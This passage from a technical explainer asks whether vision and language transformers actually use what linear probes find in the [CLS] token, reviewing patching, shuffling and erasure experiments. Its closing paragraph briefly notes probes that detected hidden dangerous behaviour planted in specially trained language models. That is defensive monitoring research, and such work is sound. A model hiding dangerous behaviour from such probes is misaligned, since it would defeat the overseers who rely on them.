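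The model's training objective can matter even more. The University of Toronto study compared two vision transformers with the same architecture on line drawings of scenes. With DINOv3, the image with the most similar vector belonged to the same category 97.9 percent of the time. With MAE, which learns by reconstructing hidden parts of images, the figure was 25.5 percent. This comparison used raw similarity, so a linear map might still recover the category from MAE's vectors, as it did with style.

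## Does the model use what a probe finds in the [CLS] token?

A probe can read information from a vector even if the model's output doesn't depend on that information. Suppose a [CLS] vector has two entries, s for sentiment and t for topic, and the final classifier multiplies s by 0 and t by 1. A probe with w = (1, 0) recovers the sentiment perfectly, but changing s never changes the model's answer.

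Researchers test whether a model uses some piece of information by changing the vector in the middle of a run and checking whether the output changes. A [CLS] vector can affect the output through the skip connection, which carries it into the next layer's [CLS] vector, and through other tokens, which can draw on it by attention. Ma and colleagues found patches drawing on [CLS] in DINOv2. They also proved that, in a simplified transformer where the direction of [CLS] stays fixed, the patch vectors all end up pointing in that direction if the patches keep drawing on [CLS].

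### Information that the task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences are in the past tense, so tense couldn't help. A probe on the resulting sentence vectors still distinguished past from present tense in 78 to 83 percent of new sentences, where guessing would give 50 percent. For networks trained on an equally large sample of the ordinary data, the figure was 80 to 83 percent. The probe's training and test sentences had different verbs, so it couldn't have relied on memorising them.

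Most of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. When the networks started with random word vectors instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent. None of these networks was a transformer. One added up word vectors, and the others were LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a sentence word by word.

In another experiment, the network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. A random half of the strings also contained a "c" further on, which was irrelevant to the task. A probe identified the strings with a "c" considerably better than chance. It was less accurate when the network had smaller vectors, so the network may encode the "c" partly because it has spare capacity.

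Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied how the training signal leads left-to-right transformers to learn such features. They call a feature useless at a position if the best possible prediction of the next token doesn't require it. Training can still produce such a feature in two ways. In "pre-caching", later tokens attend to the position, so training favours storing information there that helps with later predictions. In "circuit sharing", a feature that is useful at some positions also appears at others because the same weights process every position.

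Rofin and colleagues tested this on a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes could recover the contents of squares that didn't affect which next moves were legal, though less well than those of squares that did. The researchers split up every training update and found that pre-caching and circuit sharing both affected how the model represented the irrelevant squares, while predicting the next move had no measurable effect. In a small language model trained on children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected probes for parts of speech.

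Circuit sharing could also apply to BERT's [CLS] token, even though BERT doesn't process text from left to right. The weights that gather context for predicting a hidden word also operate at the [CLS] position, so [CLS] may pick up sentiment because sentiment helps predict hidden words elsewhere. This is a conjecture, since Rofin and colleagues didn't study BERT.

### Activation patching in a model that counts

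Activation patching needs two inputs, a source and a target, for which the model gives different answers. The researcher runs the model on the source and stores its vectors, then runs the model on the target, replacing one token's vector at a chosen layer with the corresponding vector from the source. The remaining layers run on the changed input. If the model now gives the source's answer, its output depends on something in that vector.

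Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared patching with linear probes on a vision transformer they fine-tuned to count. The model, ViT-B/32, has 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. Each image contains 1 to 10 black objects, either squares that fill one patch or rectangles that fill three. There were 100 images for each count, and three quarters of them were used for training. After fine-tuning, the model counted correctly in every training and test image.

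In the basic experiment, the model answers 2 for an image with a square and a rectangle, and 1 for an image without the rectangle. Huang and Chang copied vectors between the model's runs on the two images, in both directions, one layer at a time.

In the early layers, copying the rectangle's vectors into the image without the rectangle changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Copying the empty patches' vectors over the rectangle's changed it from 2 to 1. We would expect both results if these layers process each patch locally.

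In the middle layers, copying the square's vector from the two-object image into the one-object image raised the count to 2, and copying it the other way lowered the count to 1. The square is in both images, so by this stage its vector must contain something about the rest of the image. Copying the [CLS] vector changed the answer only in the last layers.

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token. They had only 750 training images for 768 dimensions, so a perfect training score would have meant nothing, but they report accuracy on the 250 test images:

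| Token | Layers | Probe accuracy | Does patching change the count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Early | Low | Yes |
| Object | Middle | Rising, but still weak | Yes |
| Object | Final | Above 90% | No |
| [CLS] | Early | Low | No |
| [CLS] | Middle | Above 90% | No |
| [CLS] | Final | High | Yes |

The architecture guarantees part of this result. The final classifier takes only the last layer's [CLS] vector, so in that layer patching [CLS] must produce the source's answer and patching an object token can't change the output. The mismatches are informative only in earlier layers. In one test with an image of four objects, patching an object had no effect from the tenth layer on, although [CLS] could still have taken information from that object in the last two layers.

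The same test shows that the objects' middle-layer vectors contain only a rough count. The target image had one of the four objects, a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's vectors from the four-object image raised the model's answer from 1 to 2. Copying the vector of one square as well raised it to 3 for a few layers, but no combination that Huang and Chang tried raised it to 4. They report the same general pattern across the 20 image pairs they patched, but they used only one trained model and very simple images.

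Huang and Chang's preliminary explanation is that attention is still writing to [CLS] in the middle layers. The [CLS] vector already contains a fairly accurate count at that point, but later layers add more information from the image patches, which can override whatever the researcher has copied in. By the last layers, attention has stopped writing to [CLS], so a copied vector stays as it is.

If it is right, the middle-layer count in [CLS] may still contribute to the answer. Suppose the model answers 2 when a score is positive and 1 when it is negative. For a two-object image, the middle-layer [CLS] vector contributes +1 to the score and the later updates contribute +3. For a one-object image, the contributions are −1 and −3. Patching the middle-layer vector from the two-object image into the one-object image raises the score from −4 to −2, which is not enough to change the answer from 1.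 Researchers can detect such an effect by measuring the score as well as the answer. Huang and Chang measured both, but their conclusion about [CLS] concerns changes in the answer.

Vilas and colleagues had found a related mismatch in an image classifier. They trained a linear probe for every token position and layer, ranked the patches by how well the probes identified the class, and removed patches in that order. The ranking didn't significantly predict which patches mattered to the model's decision. A ranking based on the model's own classification matrix predicted this much better, and the model kept its accuracy after they removed up to 60 percent of the patches, starting with the lowest ranked.

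### Shuffling [CLS] between images

Patching works best with pairs of images that differ in one controlled respect, which are hard to arrange with photographs. A simpler test is to randomly shuffle the [CLS] vectors among the images in a batch at a chosen layer, leaving all other tokens in place. If accuracy doesn't fall, the model can classify the images without their own [CLS] vectors from that layer.

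*Lab Note*, a blog post from January 2026, reports this test on ImageNet for five pretrained vision models: a supervised ViT, DeiT, BEiT, DINOv2 and CLIP. In each batch of 128 images, a random shuffle leaves on average one image with its own vector, which is less than 1 percent of the batch.

In all five models, linear probes on [CLS] became gradually more accurate from layer to layer, but shuffling [CLS] reduced the models' accuracy only in the last layers. This agrees with the result for the counting model and extends it to real photographs and differently trained models.

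The effect of shuffling [CLS] in the last layers depends on what the final classifier takes as input. DeiT averages the outputs from [CLS] and a second special token, and DINOv2's classifier takes both [CLS] and the average of the patches. Either model might classify an image correctly despite a wrong [CLS] vector, so the post repeats the test with the other inputs switched off. In every model except CLIP, shuffling [CLS] in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance in at least one version of the test, which confirms that shuffling removes the information.

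The classifier tested with CLIP takes only the average of the image tokens as input, so shuffling [CLS] made little difference at any layer. Yet a linear probe on the final [CLS] vector did better than this classifier. CLIP was a special case because its training used [CLS] but the added classifier did not. Whether the information counts as used can therefore depend on which classifier is added to the model.

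*Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the early information in [CLS]. The shuffling test supports only the weaker claim that the network doesn't need it. Vilas and colleagues found that the patches can build up class information without attending to [CLS], so later layers can refill [CLS] from the patches after a shuffle. The early information may still contribute when nothing is shuffled.

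*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) gives some reason to think the model does use what a probe finds in the [CLS] token. The paper replaces a vision transformer's feed-forward networks with a model whose output can be split into contributions from different layers. The final [CLS] vector drew on many earlier layers, while the patch vectors depended mainly on their own layer. But a layer can contribute to the final vector without affecting the predicted class, so this doesn't contradict the shuffling result.

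*Lab Note* also applies the supervised ViT's final classifier to the [CLS] vectors of earlier layers. At layer 5, the classifier picked the correct class for only about 10 percent of images, although on average it ranked that class above about 95 percent of the others. Probes trained separately for each layer did substantially better. [CLS] therefore seems to represent the class differently at different depths, and the final classifier may respond little to a direction that works for a probe at an earlier layer.

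### Erasing the probed direction

Patching and shuffling replace the whole [CLS] vector, so they can't show which part of it matters. Erasure targets the direction that the probe found. The researcher removes a vector's component along the probe's weights w:

h′ = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)]·w

For example, if h = (3, 4) and w = (0, 2), then w·h = 8 and w·w = 4, so h′ = (3, 4) − 2·(0, 2) = (3, 0). The probe's score for h′ is always b, so the probe puts every input in the same class. If the model's output also gets worse, the model may have depended on the erased information.

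One erasure is rarely enough, because a new probe may find another direction that also separates the classes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained one probe after another, erasing each one's directions, until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common class. As a control, they erased the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the final vectors of individual words in bert-base-uncased, the version of BERT that Marion and colleagues probed, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Without any erasure it was right 94 percent of the time, since it could see the words:

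| Erased property | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | Words right with random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Basic part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
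| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe identified the start and end of phrases far better than chance, but erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure, although six are too few to rule out a moderate relation. When BERT had to predict hidden words instead, erasing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points, slightly more than removing random directions did. BERT may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the last layer.

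The large drops are harder to interpret, because removing hundreds of directions from a 768-dimensional vector destroys a lot of other information. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for the first three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones.

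They then tried two gentler methods. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from that class's average to the average of all the others. LEACE provably removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict the property. After erasing basic parts of speech, BERT predicted 73.0 percent of words correctly with the original method, 86.9 percent with mean projection and 90.2 percent with LEACE. Random controls for the two gentler methods stayed at about 94 percent. So BERT's predictions do depend on parts of speech, but less than the original experiment suggested. The rerun didn't cover phrase boundaries, but the original method's tendency to remove too much is less of a concern there, because the removal didn't make BERT's predictions worse.

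Researchers can also patch along the probe's direction, replacing only the component of the target's vector that lies in that direction with the source's. Barez and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the information the probe found is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while erasure tests the effect of removing that information.

Recent work on language models has found many directions that are good for decoding but have little influence on the output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between broader and narrower concepts were linearly decodable in four models, but in one of them, Qwen3 14B, changing the corresponding directions often had little effect on predictions. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a truth probe's direction into features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each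 vector as a sum of a few features. Ablating features chosen partly by their activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6 percent of the time, while ablating the features best aligned with the probe changed it about a third as often.

A model may also use information on some inputs and not on others. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on final-layer vectors from trials where a language model gave the wrong answer. The probe identified the right answer in 74 percent of these trials, 37 times the chance rate. Only the output step comes after the final layer, so in these cases the vectors contained the information but the output step did not turn it into the right answer.

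### What can go wrong in a causal test

An intervention can produce a vector that never occurs in normal operation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with vectors that fill a disc of radius 1. If we take the first entry from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Such a vector does no harm if later layers ignore the difference. But it can activate parts of the network that are inactive on normal inputs, and these may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

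Copying a whole [CLS] vector avoids part of this problem, because the vector comes from a real input. The combination is still unnatural, since the [CLS] vector comes from one image and the patches from another. A drop in accuracy could therefore result from this mismatch as well as from the loss of information.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how often interventions succeed for the wrong reason. They added pathways to four language models and confirmed that these pathways stayed inactive on all of the normal test prompts. They then used a method that searches for a direction whose replacement changes the model's answer. When a planted pathway showed up as unusual activity in single units, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" came mostly from that pathway. Checking whether the changed vectors were close to natural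 ones didn't help identify these misleading successes, because on this task their vectors tended to be closer than those of genuine successes.

Liu and Chen found that in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successes relied on unusual activity in single units. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent of successes on a grammar task did, but only when the search had to avoid the direction that normally matters. The risk therefore exists, but it seems smaller for simple patches than for searches that try many directions until one works.

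Later layers can also rebuild what an intervention removes. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about basic parts of speech from the word vectors in one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. After erasure in the second half of the network, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. They didn't edit the special tokens, so later layers may have recovered some of the information from the [CLS] vector. For the same reason, their experiments don't show whether BERT uses what is in [CLS].

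Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that information is unused, because the model may have a second copy or another way to compute the answer. One remedy is to change all the likely copies at once, which in a vision model would mean replacing the class information in the patches along with the [CLS] vector.

Erasure can also remove properties that merely correlate with the target. In the BERT template sentences, for example, the probe's direction may partly encode which adjective occurs, so erasing it would remove some of that information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the model the correct labels after the erasure and retraining its output step. If performance recovers, losing the target property can explain the earlier drop. Performance recovered for most properties but not fully for grammatical relations.

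### What "use" could mean for a frozen BERT

The image models in these experiments classify images or count objects, so it is clear which output to measure. The original BERT has no sentiment output, so to test whether it uses the sentiment information that Marion and colleagues found in [CLS], we first have to choose which of its outputs to measure.

BERT might use sentiment for next-sentence prediction, which it makes from the final [CLS] vector. Sentiment could help if favourable sentences tend to follow other favourable sentences. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) found that [CLS] gathers most of its context from the tokens around the boundary between the two sentences, which makes sense for this task. To test whether sentiment matters, a researcher could erase the sentiment direction from the final [CLS] vector and check whether this changes the next-sentence prediction more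 than erasing a random direction does.

The other possible use is predicting hidden words. The final [CLS] vector can't affect these predictions, because BERT predicts each hidden word from the vector at that word's own position. But [CLS] vectors from earlier layers can, since other tokens attend to them. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), heads in BERT's early layers attend more to [CLS] than heads in later layers do. This doesn't prove that the model uses the information in [CLS], though, because heads may attend to special tokens when they have nothing useful to add.

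Patching would be a more direct test. We could hide "nice" in "Her nice dog is very brown" and replace the [CLS] vector with the one from the same text with "nice" visible, then repeat this with the vector from a version that says "mean". If BERT's guesses for the hidden word were more positive with the "nice" vector than with the "mean" vector, BERT would be using something in [CLS] that differs between the two adjectives. We could conclude that this is sentiment, and not the identity of the word, only if the guesses also shifted towards other adjectives with the same sentiment.

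For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected hidden dangerous behaviour in specially trained language models almost perfectly. Such a probe is useful as an alarm even if the model never uses the direction the probe detects. Similarly, a classifier trained on BERT's [CLS] vectors can sort reviews by sentiment whether or not BERT uses that information. Fine-tuning BERT on the reviews would give it a sentiment output, but it would also change the vectors, so tests on the fine-tuned model wouldn't show what the frozen model used.
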